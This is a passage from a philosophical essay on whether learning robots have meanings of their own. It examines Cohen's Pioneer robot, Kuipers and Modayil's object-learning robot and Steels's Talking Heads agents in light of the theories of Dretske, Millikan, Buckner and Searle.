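The researchers used labelled pictures to find the unit, and they chose the cut-off that separated "cat" from "not cat". The unit only produced a number, and no part of the network treated numbers above the cut-off differently from numbers below it. It is therefore doubtful whether the network had a class of cats before the researchers chose the cut-off. They later used such a network to name objects in ImageNet, but only after adding classifiers and retraining the whole network with labels.

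The network used its cat-face unit only to help copy images, not for inference or planning, so Le and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the network learned the concept of cat faces.

Egan discusses a similar question about David Marr's theory of vision, which includes a filter that responds to sharp changes in brightness. She identifies the filter by the mathematical function it computes, which would be the same in a world where light behaved differently. She also reports Noam Chomsky's more radical view that calling such a state a representation of an edge is loose talk, a convenient way to sort states by their role in processing. The cat unit fits both descriptions fairly well. One can specify exactly how it turns 40,000 pixels into a number without mentioning cats, and the word "cat" helps explain why that number might interest people.

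This supports those who think the unit's content is derived. Someone who had searched with pictures of fluffy slippers might have picked out the same unit and called it a slipper detector. Searle could make this point without his Chinese room argument, because nothing in the network would go wrong if the unit fired at a slipper.

The researchers did not create the correlation with cats, however. They found no unit in the untrained network that came close to 74.8%. Dretske holds that information of this kind is objective and exists whether or not anybody knows how to extract it. He seems right about the correlation, but the unit's firing also correlates with foxes, slippers and patterns of pixels, and the researchers singled out cats.

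Researchers have since connected label-free networks to robots. *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025) reports that a robot handling objects did at least as well with visual input from DINOv3 as with input from an older network trained on labels. No machine's actions depended on the cat unit, but if this robot's visual system confused a cup with a shadow, the robot could reach for the wrong place and fail, even if no person ever looked at the network's units.

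## A robot that groups its own sensor records and plans with them

The Pioneer 1 robot at the University of Massachusetts acted on some of the classes it had formed itself. Between about 1999 and 2002, Paul Cohen and his colleagues there tried to get the robot to learn what its sensor readings meant by letting it drive around a laboratory and run into things. The class based on seven collisions with a wall was one result.

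### From readings to prototypes

The robot had two driven wheels and a gripper. A remote computer collected about forty sensor readings from it by radio ten times a second. Rosenstein and Cohen's program searched these readings for sudden changes, such as the wheels stalling or the bump switch closing, and kept the five seconds of data around each change as a record.

The program then had to measure how alike two records were. For each sensor, it compared the two sets of readings with the same distance formula that Harnad and colleagues had used for their hidden units. Here are three invented records of a bump switch, where 1 means closed:

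| Record | Readings |
|---|---|
| Late bump | 0 0 0 1 1 |
| Early bump | 0 1 1 1 1 |
| No bump | 0 0 0 0 0 |

The late bump differs from the early bump at two moments, and from the record with no bump at two moments. Both distances are √2, so by this measure the late bump is as far from the early bump as it is from no bump at all. Rosenstein and Cohen avoided most of this trouble by centring every record on the sudden change. Tim Oates, another member of the group, used dynamic time warping, which stretches and squeezes one record in time until it fits the other as well as possible, then measures the remaining mismatch. The mismatch between the two bumps would be zero.

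Sensors also use different units, so a sonar reading in millimetres would outweigh a switch that gives only 0 or 1. Rosenstein and Cohen's program therefore learned one or two typical patterns for each sensor and described a new record by its relative similarity to them. For the infrared beam across the front of the gripper, the record of a small cup had 82.9% of its similarity to one pattern and 17.1% to another. With a ball, the second figure rose to 26.6% because the ball rolled away through the beam after the robot had stopped. At first the program gave weight only to sensors whose readings had changed suddenly, so it ignored the battery level when the robot hit a wall.

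The program merged the most similar records into groups, then merged those groups into larger ones. It averaged the readings in each group to get a prototype.

### Recognising and predicting

To test the method, Rosenstein and Cohen had the robot repeatedly turn at random, approach the object most nearly straight ahead, stop after touching it and back away. It continued until it had met each of six objects at least five times. Every object had the same red mark, so the camera could find the objects but not tell them apart. Records of the same object mostly ended up close together. In one run, the method put the ball, the cups and a desk leg in one large group and the wall in another, which separated the things the gripper could grasp from the one thing that would not move. Rosenstein and Cohen give no accuracy figure, and thirty records is a small test.

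*Learning Concepts by Interaction* (Cohen, 2000) describes a test of Oates's method on more than 150 episodes, which people first sorted by hand. For every pair of episodes, the researchers checked whether the program agreed with the people about whether the two belonged in the same group. It agreed on more than 90% of pairs.

That percentage may be less impressive than it sounds, because most pairs belong apart in any sorting with many groups. Suppose a person sorts 150 episodes into ten groups of fifteen. Of the 11,175 pairs, she puts 10,125 apart. A useless program that gave every episode its own group would agree with her on 90.6% of the pairs. Oates's program did not do that, but we can't tell how well it did from the percentage alone. Agreement with people is also a test of whether the robot's classes resemble ours, and classes that seem strange to us could still be useful to the robot.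 Cohen and colleagues care about the resemblance because it would be hard to talk to a robot that divided up its experience in an unfamiliar way.

A robot can use prototypes by finding the one closest to its latest readings. Rosenstein and Cohen plotted the results over five approaches to a small ball. Before anything crossed the gripper's beams, the best match was the small cup, because its prototype has the front beam interrupted for the shortest time. The robot could not reliably separate the ball from the small cup until about 1.8 seconds after the first sudden change, when the ball rolled away. If the robot's goal is to find a ball, the planner can also use a falling distance to the ball prototype as a sign of progress.

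### Planning

Matt Schmill, a doctoral student in the group, turned prototypes into steps for plans. His program learned rules that give the probability that an action taken in one state will lead to a particular other state. It learned these rules by building decision trees, which identify the features of a situation that best separate one outcome from another. For example, it might find that closing the gripper usually leads to holding something if the gripper's beams are broken beforehand, and rarely does otherwise. If the robot's goal is then to hold something and the beams are clear, it searches for an action that usually breaks them, such as driving towards a red patch.

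The robot planned to reach states in which it could perform one of its own actions, and a drive resembling curiosity led it to favour things it had not done recently or did not recognise. Every action added records, which revised the prototypes. Cohen and colleagues report that Schmill showed the robot planned more often and more reliably as it gained experience, but they give no numbers.

### Indication that informs action

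Cohen and colleagues call a representation meaningful if it reliably indicates something about the external world and the system uses that information to decide what to do. For example, sonar readings that reliably indicate an imminent collision are meaningful to a robot that uses them to decide when to stop.

They apply this definition strictly to their own work. Another of their programs grouped episodes by how likely one state was to follow another, and its groups also agreed well with people's. But the robot never used the groups, so the researchers don't call them meaningful to the robot. A further program learned from 22,535 sets of readings that when the robot pushes an object, it touches the object, stops, and then moves forward while pushing. People can read that pattern easily, but the robot did nothing with it, so the researchers don't call it meaningful to the robot either. By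 this standard, the cat unit would not have been meaningful to its network.

The definition still seems too broad. In many thermostats, a metal strip bends as the room warms and switches off the heating. The strip's shape indicates the temperature and the thermostat uses this, but an engineer made the connection. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske had dealt with such cases by adding the condition that the state must have acquired the function of indicating something through learning.

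Suppose a kitten hears someone open a tin and then gets fed. A state of its brain indicates the noise but at first has no particular effect on what the kitten does. After a few meals, this state makes the kitten run to the kitchen. It has come to cause running because it indicates that food is on the way, so its meaning helps to explain the behaviour. The strip in the thermostat also controls something because of what it indicates, but only because an engineer knew what it indicates.

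Schmill's rules nearly meet Dretske's condition. If a rule includes broken beams before the gripper closes, that is because they went with successful grasps in the robot's own records, not because anyone programmed in the connection.

### Cohen and Litch's objections

In *What are contentful mental states?*, Cohen and Litch (1999) found Dretske's theory attractive in many ways but objected that it relies on a distinction between kinds of representation that nobody can maintain in practice when studying robots. Cohen and colleagues later connected this problem with the learning condition, which they doubted could remain a requirement for having content.

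When the Pioneer plans around a collision, it is hard to say whether the state that guides it has a learned function or one that people assigned. People wrote the rule that detects a closing bump switch and the planner that uses the collision prototype, but the program learned the prototype and which action to expect a collision from. An engineer could also copy the prototype into a second robot, where it would do the same job without any learning. Cohen and Beal accept that a sufficiently determined engineer could reproduce what a system has learned for any particular task. They object to doing this by hand mainly because it takes too much work.

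Dretske could reply that a distinction can be real even if it is hard to apply. Under his theory, we have to ask why a state causes what it does, and part of the answer for the copied prototype is still that the first robot learned it. I think this reply protects the theory as an account of what content is, but it gives engineers no clean way to tell which of a robot's states have content.

Cohen and Litch also object that Dretske fails to distinguish between representations with different kinds of content. The prototype for rolling past a cup is about a whole episode, if it is about anything. No part of it stands for the cup, so the robot could not use it to obey the instruction "Turn toward the cup". Oates's system for learning words had states for single objects. It could create one whenever a coloured patch in the camera picture was large enough, and store the patch's colour, height and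 width. It then learned from people's speech when they were likely to use a word. People tend to say "square", for example, when an object's height and width are nearly equal.

Both kinds of state indicate something and inform action, so Dretske's conditions don't distinguish between them, although only one lets the robot single out a cup. The objection seems right, and Dretske would need a separate account of how representations differ in structure. But the example is also awkward for Cohen's group, which acknowledges that the robot did not learn its states for objects.

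### The user of a sign

Dretske's account belongs to teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain content by function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because animals still have hearts as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. A heart that stops pumping fails to perform its function. Teleosemantic theories treat a false belief similarly, as a state that occurs when the conditions for performing its function are missing.

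Ruth Millikan's version, from 1984, emphasises the system that uses a sign. When a beaver senses danger it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. On her view, the slap means danger because diving in response has helped beavers survive only when there really was danger. This holds even if many slaps are false alarms, which would make a slap a poor indicator of danger. More generally, Millikan holds that a sign is about whatever must be true for the system that uses it to do its job in the way that explains why that system exists.

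The user of the Pioneer's prototypes is its planner. Suppose a plan relies on the wall prototype to predict that the robot will stop. A heavy crate stops the robot as well as a wall does, so the plan succeeds with either. On Millikan's approach, the prototype is therefore about things that stop the robot, and grouping the crate with the walls is not a mistake. But if a hanging sheet gives the same sonar readings as a wall, the planner will predict a stop, the sheet will give way, and the plan will fail. Grouping the sheet with the walls therefore looks like a real error, one that doesn't depend on an engineer pointing it out.

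The early match between the ball and the small cup is harder to count as an error. It would be an error if the planner took an action at that moment that works only with cups. Otherwise, the match means only that the readings so far are closest to those for a cup.

A more serious difficulty is that the planner's goals are themselves patterns of sensor readings. If somebody tapes over the gripper's beams, the readings may match the prototype for holding a cup, and the planner will then register its goal as reached. By its own standard the planner has made no error, which suggests that the prototype is about interrupted beams and not about cups. Beavers do not have this problem, because a beaver that feels safe can still be eaten. To say that the taped robot is mistaken about a cup, one would have to find a purpose for the planner beyond producing certain sensor readings, and the obvious candidate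 is what the engineers wanted it for.

Dretske's version has trouble with error for another reason. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that Dretske's appeal to learning does not make misrepresentation possible, because what a state naturally means does not change over time. Like the fox in Fodor's objection, a sheet that produces the match today could have produced it during learning, so the match never strictly indicated a wall. Millikan avoids this objection because she does not require the sign to be reliable. Cohen's group also avoids it, by requiring reliability but not certainty. But the disjunction problem then returns, because the match is a fairly reliable sign of several things.

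Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think that neither Dretske nor Millikan has explained genuine representation. *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, a review of their work, says they would describe such systems as responding to signs that have no content. The reviewer considers the dispute merely verbal. In the Pioneer's case it is partly verbal, since both sides can agree on how the planner works. But only a state with content can be false, so they would still disagree about whether the robot is wrong about the sheet or has merely acted unsuccessfully.

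### A duplicate with no history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home and talks just as Davidson would. Davidson denied that Swampman has thoughts, because it has never encountered any of the things it seems to talk about. Many philosophers find this denial hard to believe and use the case to argue against teleosemantics. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* names the theories of Millikan, David Papineau, Dretske and Karen Neander among the targets, since all of them make content depend on history.

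A close parallel to Swampman would be a robot whose memory fills with random numbers that happen to match the Pioneer's exactly. It would predict collisions and plan grasps as well as the Pioneer from the first second, and no engineer could tell the two machines apart by examining or testing them. Teleosemantics still implies that its prototypes are not yet about anything. A robot given a copy of the Pioneer's memory is a weaker parallel because its prototypes do have a history, since they result from what the Pioneer went through.

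Teleosemanticists can accept this result and point out that functions work the same way. Swampman's heart pumps blood, but on their account pumping isn't its function, because the heart has no ancestors. This is consistent, though it won't persuade somebody who thinks Swampman obviously knows where he lives. Shea instead asks why people attribute content. He considers three possible reasons and argues that two support giving history a role and the third is at least compatible with it. If people attribute content partly to explain how a system came to succeed, a system that succeeds by coincidence lacks what those attributions explain.

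The disagreement would not last long for the Pioneer, which revises its prototypes after every action, so the accidental robot would soon have prototypes that its own collisions had helped to shape. But this makes the first few minutes look stranger, because the robot would gain content without getting better at anything.

### What people supplied and what evolution supplies

Cohen lists the help he and his colleagues gave the robot in the experiment with 150 episodes. They wrote the programs that moved it, divided the readings into episodes, limited the number of sensor values and set a threshold for adding an episode to a group. They did not label the episodes or aim for particular groups, and he concludes that the robot's "ontology of activities is its own".

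A simulation supports him. The researchers programmed two simulated agents with nine behaviours, such as crashing into the other agent or avoiding it, and used a program to sort the agents' encounters by how the distance between them changed. The program found six groups. In one, the agents rushed past each other, turned round and then touched. The researchers had never noticed this pattern, so they can hardly have decided in advance that the program should include it.

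But some of Rosenstein and Cohen's choices had large effects. When they allowed only one typical pattern per sensor, the program could not separate some encounters with the ball from encounters with the cups, but with two patterns it could. The number they picked therefore determined whether the robot would have a class that reflected the fact that balls roll away, even though they did not tell the program this.

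Animals do not choose their sensors or their measures of similarity either. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) reports that infants seem to have some understanding of distance and of the fact that objects continue to exist when out of sight, which suggests that they start with more than many empiricists supposed. Cohen and Beal deliberately gave their robot some of what infants appear to have, including a bias towards treating a stable pattern as the same thing when the light or the viewing angle changes. In *The Role and Nature of Learning for an Artifact*, Bryson defines learning broadly enough to include hardware design, and compares this with saying that evolution has learned to give birds of prey hooked beaks.

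Infants have built-in equipment and still have meanings of their own, so built-in equipment is not enough to make a system's meanings belong to somebody else. A defender of Searle can reply that evolution has no intentions, whereas an engineer knows what a wall is and may pass that knowledge on through the design. This reply is good for the medical expert systems, whose makers decided what each symbol stood for, but weaker for systems whose makers did not know which classes would emerge. People bred sheepdogs to herd sheep, and nobody concludes that a dog's perception of a sheep is about sheep only because of what its breeders wanted. The comparison is limited, though, because breeders started with animals that could already perceive.

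The robot also differs from an infant in where its ways of comparing things come from, which matters especially for teleosemantics. An infant's ways of comparing what it sees presumably exist because they helped its ancestors deal with real objects, so evolution gives them functions that concern the outside world. Rosenstein and Cohen chose the robot's measure of distance for their own convenience, because it was fast and simple and because of their earlier work with a simulator.

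Cohen and Beal describe the robot's goals as "Its goals, not ours" because its curiosity mechanism selects them without human input. That is true of each particular goal, but people wrote the mechanism, and a defender of Searle would call it curiosity only in the as-if sense. Infants don't choose to be curious either, but an infant that never explored would grow up unable to look after itself. If the engineers deleted the Pioneer's curiosity, the robot would sit still and be no worse off.

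## A robot that tests its classes by prediction

Benjamin Kuipers, a roboticist then at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed a robot whose classes would be treated more like hypotheses than the Pioneer's were. It would guess which objects and places caused its sensor readings, use the guesses to predict more readings, and drop guesses that led to bad predictions. He thought such a robot would have intentionality of its own, and that a rich enough version would be conscious.

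### Too much data to store

Kuipers (2008), in *Drinking from the firehose of experience*, starts from a practical problem. Two colour cameras with 640 by 480 pixels, 24 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second produce

2 × 640 × 480 × 24 × 30 ≈ 442 million bits a second.

A robot can't store or reason about all of this, so it needs a way to find the parts that matter while they are still available. Kuipers calls his solution a tracker. It keeps pointers to a changing region of the data, such as the pixels that show a pedestrian, and an up-to-date description of what is there. To find the colour of the pedestrian's coat, the robot can sample the pixels the tracker points to. Each tracker is also a guess that something outside the robot accounts for that part of the data.

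In *Consciousness*, a shorter paper from 2005, Kuipers adds a torrent of sensor data to Searle's room. The data flows in through one wall and out through the other, and the man follows his rules to make notes on it. Searle had already considered symbols from a camera, so this wouldn't impress him. But Kuipers also points out that we are all "locked inside our own skulls" and receive only coded signals along nerve fibres. If coded input ruled out meaning, it would rule it out for people too. That seems right, but Searle can agree and still hold that the brain does something with its signals that a program cannot do.

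### Singling out movable objects

Joseph Modayil, a doctoral student of Kuipers, worked with him on a robot that learned about objects in this way. It was a small wheeled machine with a laser that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle at each degree, about 40 cm above the floor. Modayil and Kuipers (2008), in *The initial development of object knowledge by a learning robot*, describe how it worked:

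1. The robot makes a map of the floor, divided into small cells, on the assumption that nothing moves.
2. If a laser reading falls in a cell that the robot had confidently marked as empty, the map has failed there. The robot groups such readings into a "snapshot" if they lie within half a metre of one another.
3. It links each snapshot to the one that clearly follows it a moment later, which gives it a tracker. If no snapshot clearly follows, the tracker ends.
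4. It combines views of the object from several sides into a shape. If the shape is close enough to a stored one, the object goes into that class. Otherwise the robot starts a new class.

The object need not be moving when the robot detects it. If somebody leaves a bin in a corridor, the robot can detect it because it earlier found that piece of floor empty. A bin that was already there when the robot first arrived would be part of the map.

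Modayil and Kuipers had the robot record the shapes of ten objects, including bins, chairs and a yoga ball, on five occasions each. Shapes recorded from the same object were very similar, so the robot's classes could match the ten objects well. Each class grouped encounters with one particular thing, such as a certain red chair, rather than chairs in general. However, the shapes of the three chairs were fairly similar to one another, and so were those of the bins.

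The robot then learned what it could do to an object. For about ten minutes it drove and turned at random near a recycling bin, while a program looked for rules about which movements had which effects. It scored each rule as follows:

score = ∛(precision × recall × repeatability)

Precision is how often the movement has the effect when the rule's conditions hold. Recall is the share of the effect's occurrences that the rule covers. Repeatability is how often the conditions still hold a moment later. For example, a rule with a precision of 0.7, a recall of 0.5 and a repeatability of 0.8 would score about 0.65. The program discarded any rule that scored below 0.5.

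One surviving rule was that driving forward moves an object if the object is within 22 cm and roughly straight ahead. The program found no reliable rule for turning the bin round, because the bin tended to slide off the robot's bumper.

Finally, the researchers had the robot face the bin, approach it, and push it to a spot two metres away. It succeeded in all ten attempts at each task. In the pushing task, the robot took a little over four minutes on average and left the bin an average of 9 cm from the target. Modayil and Kuipers (2007), in *Autonomous Development of a Grounded Object Ontology by a Learning Robot*, say the times varied a lot because the robot kept trying until it succeeded.

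### What testing adds to sorting

A program that only sorts could keep grouping a crate with the walls forever. If it also tests its classes, it can change them when a prediction fails, as the man with the numbered slips changed one of his piles.

Modayil and Kuipers's robot does some of this too. A reading in a supposedly empty cell shows that the map was wrong, and the robot responds by adding an object. *Bootstrap Learning for Object Discovery* (Modayil and Kuipers, 2004) describes an earlier version, which also threw out stored views of an object when they conflicted with the robot's current readings.

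But the robot missed other errors. When two people walked close together, it lost both trackers and started a single new one for the pair. When they separated, this tracker followed one person and the robot started another for the second. It then had the right number of trackers, but it never detected that the pair had been two people all along, which only the researchers could see.

The shape classes were also less like hypotheses than Kuipers's proposal suggests. When a shape didn't fit, the robot made a new class, and the papers describe no step in which a failed prediction changes an old one. The robot also didn't test its pushing rule on objects too heavy to move, because the researchers were afraid this would damage it. They suggest that a sturdier robot could learn which objects it can't push. So Kuipers was partly describing what he hoped to build when he claimed that the robot continually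 rejects models that predict badly.

### Where the meanings are supposed to be

Kuipers expects Searle to say that a tracker's intentionality is derived from the person who programmed it. He replies that a robot can learn to make its own trackers, and cites a simulated robot that he and David Pierce described in 1997. The robot started with no information about what its sensors and motors did. It moved at random, inferred that sensors with similar readings were probably near each other, and used this to discover that the sensors formed a ring. It then learned how each motor signal changed the readings around the ring, and found commands that let it reliably do useful things, such as follow a wall. Finally, it built a map of places and the paths between them.

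This is good evidence that a programmer need not tell the robot which sensor faces forwards. But Kuipers calls the demonstration preliminary, and the robot that learned about objects had more help. Modayil and Kuipers wrote the functions for distance, angle and shape by hand, gave the robot a procedure for computing the view from another position, and arranged the bin so that the robot would have varied experiences.

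Kuipers is less clear about what the robot's symbols are about. He says their meanings are entities in the robot's own model, not in the external world, yet he tells Searle that new symbols refer to objects in the external world. He could hold both views if the symbol refers to the bin itself and the model supplies the robot's way of representing it. He would then have to explain why the model is a model of the bin. His answer is that it corresponds to the world well enough for plans to work, but a model can correspond usefully to several things at once.

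### Buckner's forward-looking theory

The philosopher Cameron Buckner has a theory that might let us choose between them. Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* proposes that a state is about, roughly, whatever property the learner's own error correction is likely to make the state track better in the learner's environment, if the state changes at all.

Buckner's three-year-old daughter, who had never been able to tell cats from tigers, saw a tiger at the zoo and said, "Look at the big kitty!" Buckner thinks she had a concept of cats and misapplied it, because children who learn of this mistake reliably go on to separate cats from tigers. A theory that considers only what she had learned to distinguish might instead imply that her concept covered both and that she had made no mistake.

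Buckner requires the learner only to notice failed predictions, not to know in advance where her corrections will end up. Someone who takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects it to quack, and when it doesn't, she may start to give more weight to quacking. Some corrections will make things worse, but those will lead to more failed predictions, so they are less likely to last. So a change isn't right just because the learner has made it.

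Buckner contrasts the child with a frog that snaps at small pellets as readily as at flies and will never learn not to. He says the frog's state lacks this kind of content, although it may have a simpler kind. In his view, if a learner cannot improve, its states are not about anything beyond what it can distinguish at its best.

The theory also suggests experiments. Researchers had long disagreed about whether animals such as ravens understand that a rival can see them or just react to where it is looking. In 2016 Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner trained ravens to use a peephole to see where a person was hiding food. Later, the ravens hid their own food near an open peephole while a recording of another raven played next door. They behaved as if a rival was watching, although there was no rival whose gaze they could react to. Buckner concludes that the ravens' earlier states had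 already been about seeing, since the ravens could connect them with a new sign that a rival could see them. Some sceptics remain unconvinced.

### Comparison with theories that look to the past

Suppose every narrow object a robot has encountered moved when pushed, and it now tries to push a narrow steel post bolted to the floor. Dretske's early theory doesn't clearly imply that the robot has made a mistake, because during learning, membership in its class guaranteed both that an object was narrow and that it would move. On Millikan's theory the robot has made a mistake, because its pushing plans worked only when things moved. Buckner can agree with Millikan if the robot would learn from failures like this one to separate posts from bins. Modayil and Kuipers's robot could not do that, so on Buckner's theory its class was not about what it could move.

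Buckner's theory seems to handle the robot whose memory matches the Pioneer's by chance better than teleosemantics does. If the two robots would correct their classes in the same way, the accidental robot should have the same content as the Pioneer as soon as it exists, whereas under teleosemantics it would acquire content only later. But Buckner's definition requires the error correction to be "properly functioning". He would need to explain what makes it function properly without appealing to evolution or to the designers' intentions, or content would again depend on the past.

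Buckner's theory has more trouble with learners that stop learning. Suppose engineers permanently delete the part of a robot's program that corrects its classes. The classes and their history stay the same, but the theory seems to imply that some of the robot's mistakes are no longer mistakes. That would be very odd for a person, since someone whose brain damage prevented her from ever learning again would still be wrong if she called a fox a cat. A theory based on past history can easily account for her mistake.

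### A useful but false class

A class can also be useful because it errs on the side of caution. Suppose a robot has fallen down a dark stairwell and now avoids every dark patch of floor. Of the 100 dark patches in its building, 5 are stairwells and 95 are mats. The robot predicts a drop at all of them, so it is wrong about the mats, but it never drives onto one and so never detects these errors. If it falls down another stairwell that looked grey in poor light, it will start to avoid grey patches too. The class is useful because a fall could wreck the robot and a detour takes only a few seconds.

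Millikan would treat the robot's responses to the mats as false alarms, like a beaver's tail slap when there is no danger. Avoiding dark patches helped the robot only where there was a drop, so on her view the class is about drops. On Buckner's theory, the class seems to be about dark and grey patches, because the robot's corrections are moving it towards those patches and will never remove the mats from it. The robot would then be right about every mat, which is hard to accept, since the robot predicts a drop where there is none.

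Buckner could reply that we should ask what the robot would do if it got good evidence of its mistake. If somebody pushed it across several mats and it then stopped avoiding them, its class was about drops. That verdict is more plausible, but it doesn't fit easily with his definition, which is about the corrections that are likely in the robot's environment, where nobody is going to push it across mats. If no evidence would change the class, Buckner would accept that it is only about dark and grey patches.

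Kuipers's argument has a similar problem. He says that natural selection keeps models accurate because an agent whose model differs too much from the world will not survive. But in this building, a robot that is wrong about 95 patches out of 100 may last longer than one that takes more risks to be accurate.

### The objection from consciousness

None of these theories mentions feeling, and some philosophers think that without feeling there is no understanding. By 2010 Searle was describing the Chinese room as proof that running a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that his 1980 argument does not directly support adding consciousness to the conclusion. The man in the room is conscious the whole time but doesn't understand Chinese. Still, the addition fits Searle's later view that every conscious state feels like something,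 even thinking that two plus two equals four. On that view, a robot could correct its classes perfectly and still lack the conscious feeling a person has when she grasps a meaning.

The philosopher Terence Horgan argued in 2013 that the real lesson of the Chinese room is that original intentionality requires states with a felt character that is itself about something. If so, a robot without feelings has no states that are about anything in their own right, however well it tests them. Harnad takes the more moderate view that a robot could have symbols grounded in the world and still lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding.

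Horgan's view is attractive in cases like the stairwell. We can argue about whether the robot's class is about drops or dark patches, but a person afraid of falling seems to know that she fears a drop, without studying her past or predicting what she will learn. Still, her feeling may not settle what her fear is about. Fear of a real drop could feel exactly like fear of a perfect painting of one, so the feeling alone can't determine which is in front of her. Horgan can say that both fears represent a drop and only the surroundings differ, but he would then need something besides feeling to explain which particular thing each fear is about.

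There also seem to be states that have content but that nobody feels, such as the brain's calculation of the distance between a hand and a cup. A defender of Horgan can say that these states get their content from their links with conscious ones. This works for people, but a robot without conscious states would have no such source of content. Someone who thinks the calculation is about the cup even without such links will see no reason to treat the robot differently.

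A feeling of understanding is not enough for understanding. A student can feel that she understands a proof and then discover that she has missed an obvious error in it. Harnad can accept this, since he says only that a robot may lack the feeling, not that the feeling would be enough. But if a robot with feelings and a robot without them made exactly the same predictions and corrections, no test of their classes could distinguish them. Testing can therefore help show whether a robot performs well, and perhaps what its states are about, but not whether it consciously grasps anything.

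### Kuipers's answers to Searle

In a 2004 book, Searle listed eleven features of consciousness that any theory should explain. Kuipers addresses all eleven, and four of his answers are relevant to meaning.

Searle says that we see tables and people, not blurs and fragments, and that we can see the same picture in two ways. Kuipers suggests that trackers compete to interpret the same data. For the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, two high-level trackers would exclude each other while sharing the lower-level trackers for lines and edges. This is a sensible explanation of how such perception functions, and it could be right whether or not the system has any experience of seeing a duck.

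Kuipers says that a tracker provides exactly the intentionality Searle asks for, because it connects a description with the part of the sensor data that an object produces. He adds that this intentionality is intrinsic if the robot learned its useful trackers from uninterpreted experience. He explains how a description can stay connected with a moving object, but he assumes that a learned connection of this kind is enough for the description to be about the object. Searle rejects that assumption.

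Kuipers explains the felt quality of experience by the amount of information in it. A stored symbol for "red" needs about a dozen bits at most, while the data from even a small red area contain vastly more. While he looks at an apple, he can answer a new question about its streaks by looking again, but months later he can't answer it from memory. The extra data also help to rule out wrong interpretations of what he sees. The amount of information therefore explains why seeing is more detailed and reliable than remembering. It explains vividness less convincingly, since a toothache can be more vivid than a view of a whole valley, although the eyes presumably supply far more data than the tooth. Kuipers also assumes that taking in the information feels like something at all.

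The last of the four is subjectivity, the fact that experiences exist only from somebody's point of view. Kuipers says that a robot has a first-person point of view if it alone receives data from its own sensors and controls its own body. This explains a difference between what a robot can find out about itself and what others can find out about it. It also fits a case of Searle's in which a surgeon stimulated a patient's brain to make his arm rise, and the patient said that the surgeon had done it. But private data and control are not obviously the same as experience. Kuipers admits that a robot's data and control may not have to be private, and engineers could send one robot's data to a second computer without anyone thinking that the two machines had shared an experience.

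In 2005 Kuipers wrote that we know a robot is conscious if its inner workings fit his model. In 2008 he still claimed that a suitable robot could be conscious, but he admitted that he had not explained why taking in any amount of information should feel like anything. He suggested that this might not be a real question. Biologists stopped looking for a special ingredient of life as they learned how cells copy themselves and use their genes, and he thought research on consciousness might go the same way. The comparison depends on the assumption that explaining everything a conscious system does leaves nothing else to explain. Searle rejects that assumption because he thinks a complete description of what a person's brain does would still leave out how it feels to that person.

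## Robots that invent classes and agree on names for them

Modayil and Kuipers's robot worked alone, so its classes did not have to match another robot's. Luc Steels, an artificial intelligence researcher at the University of Brussels and a Sony laboratory in Paris, built robots that formed their own classes and had to talk to each other about them. The robots invented the words, and a word was useful only if another robot could use it to identify the object the first had picked.

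Steels's best-known experiment ran from 1999 to 2001. *The Talking Heads experiment* describes sites in Antwerp, Brussels, Paris, Tokyo, London, Cambridge and elsewhere, linked through the internet. The robots were cameras that could pan and tilt to look at shapes on a whiteboard. The agents that used these cameras were programs, so they could travel between sites. People could play with the agents and influence their language, which makes it harder to say how much the agents did by themselves.

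### One round with numbers

The agents start without any classes or words. Each round begins with the discrimination game, in which one agent, the speaker, picks an object in the scene and looks for a class that contains this object and no other. In the guessing game that follows, the speaker names the class, and a second agent, the hearer, uses the name to guess which object the speaker picked and points to it.

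Here is an invented scene, with both measurements on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Shape | Distance from the left edge | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Square | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Circle | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Suppose the speaker picks the triangle and has only two classes so far, the left half of the board and the right half. The triangle and the square are both in the left half, so neither class singles out the triangle, and the speaker has to divide one of its ranges further. It could cut the left half at 0.25, which would leave the triangle alone on the far left. It could also cut the size range at 0.5, since the triangle is the only small shape.

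The new class has no name, so the speaker combines random syllables and says "wabado". The hearer doesn't know the word, so the game fails. According to *the Talking Heads*, a page on the project's website, the hearer can then look for a property that identifies the object and learn that property as the word's meaning. If the hearer has already divided the size range but not the distance range, it will learn that "wabado" means small.

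Each agent keeps a score for every pairing of a word with a class. After a success, it raises the score of the pairing it used and lowers the scores of competing pairings. After a failure, it lowers the score of the pairing it used. Suppose scores start at 0.5 and change by 0.1. The next scene has a small circle on the far left and a large square on the right. The speaker picks the circle and says "wabado", the hearer points to the small shape, and each agent raises its score to 0.6, even though they mean different things by the word.

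They would find this out only in a scene with, for example, a large shape on the far left and a small one on the right. If the speaker picks the large shape, the hearer points to the wrong one. Both scores then fall back to 0.5, and the hearer can try "far left" as another meaning. After many such scenes, they should settle on one meaning.

### What talking does to the classes

In *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language* (2005), Steels and Belpaeme used colour to study how a population could develop classes similar enough for communication. They built models inspired by three views about people: that colour classes are inborn, that each person learns them from experience, and that culture shapes them. They did not claim to settle which view is true.

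*The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what’s next?* (Steels, 2008) describes a robot version of the colour game. Two robots walk up to a table with colour samples on it, and one names a sample for the other to find. Each class is a region around a typical colour, rather than half of a divided range, and an agent that can't tell the chosen sample from the others adds a new typical colour. In a population of 20 agents, success at both games rose as they played more rounds, until the hearer almost always found the right sample. With three samples on the table, a hearer that guessed at random would find it a third of the time.

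Agents that played only the discrimination game also learned to tell the samples apart, but their classes varied much more from one agent to another. In the guessing game, agents also scored their classes by how well communication went, which made the classes more alike, though never identical. The researchers did not choose the boundaries between classes, but they strongly influenced them by choosing the samples. If they showed the agents only shades of blue, the agents developed very fine distinctions among blues.

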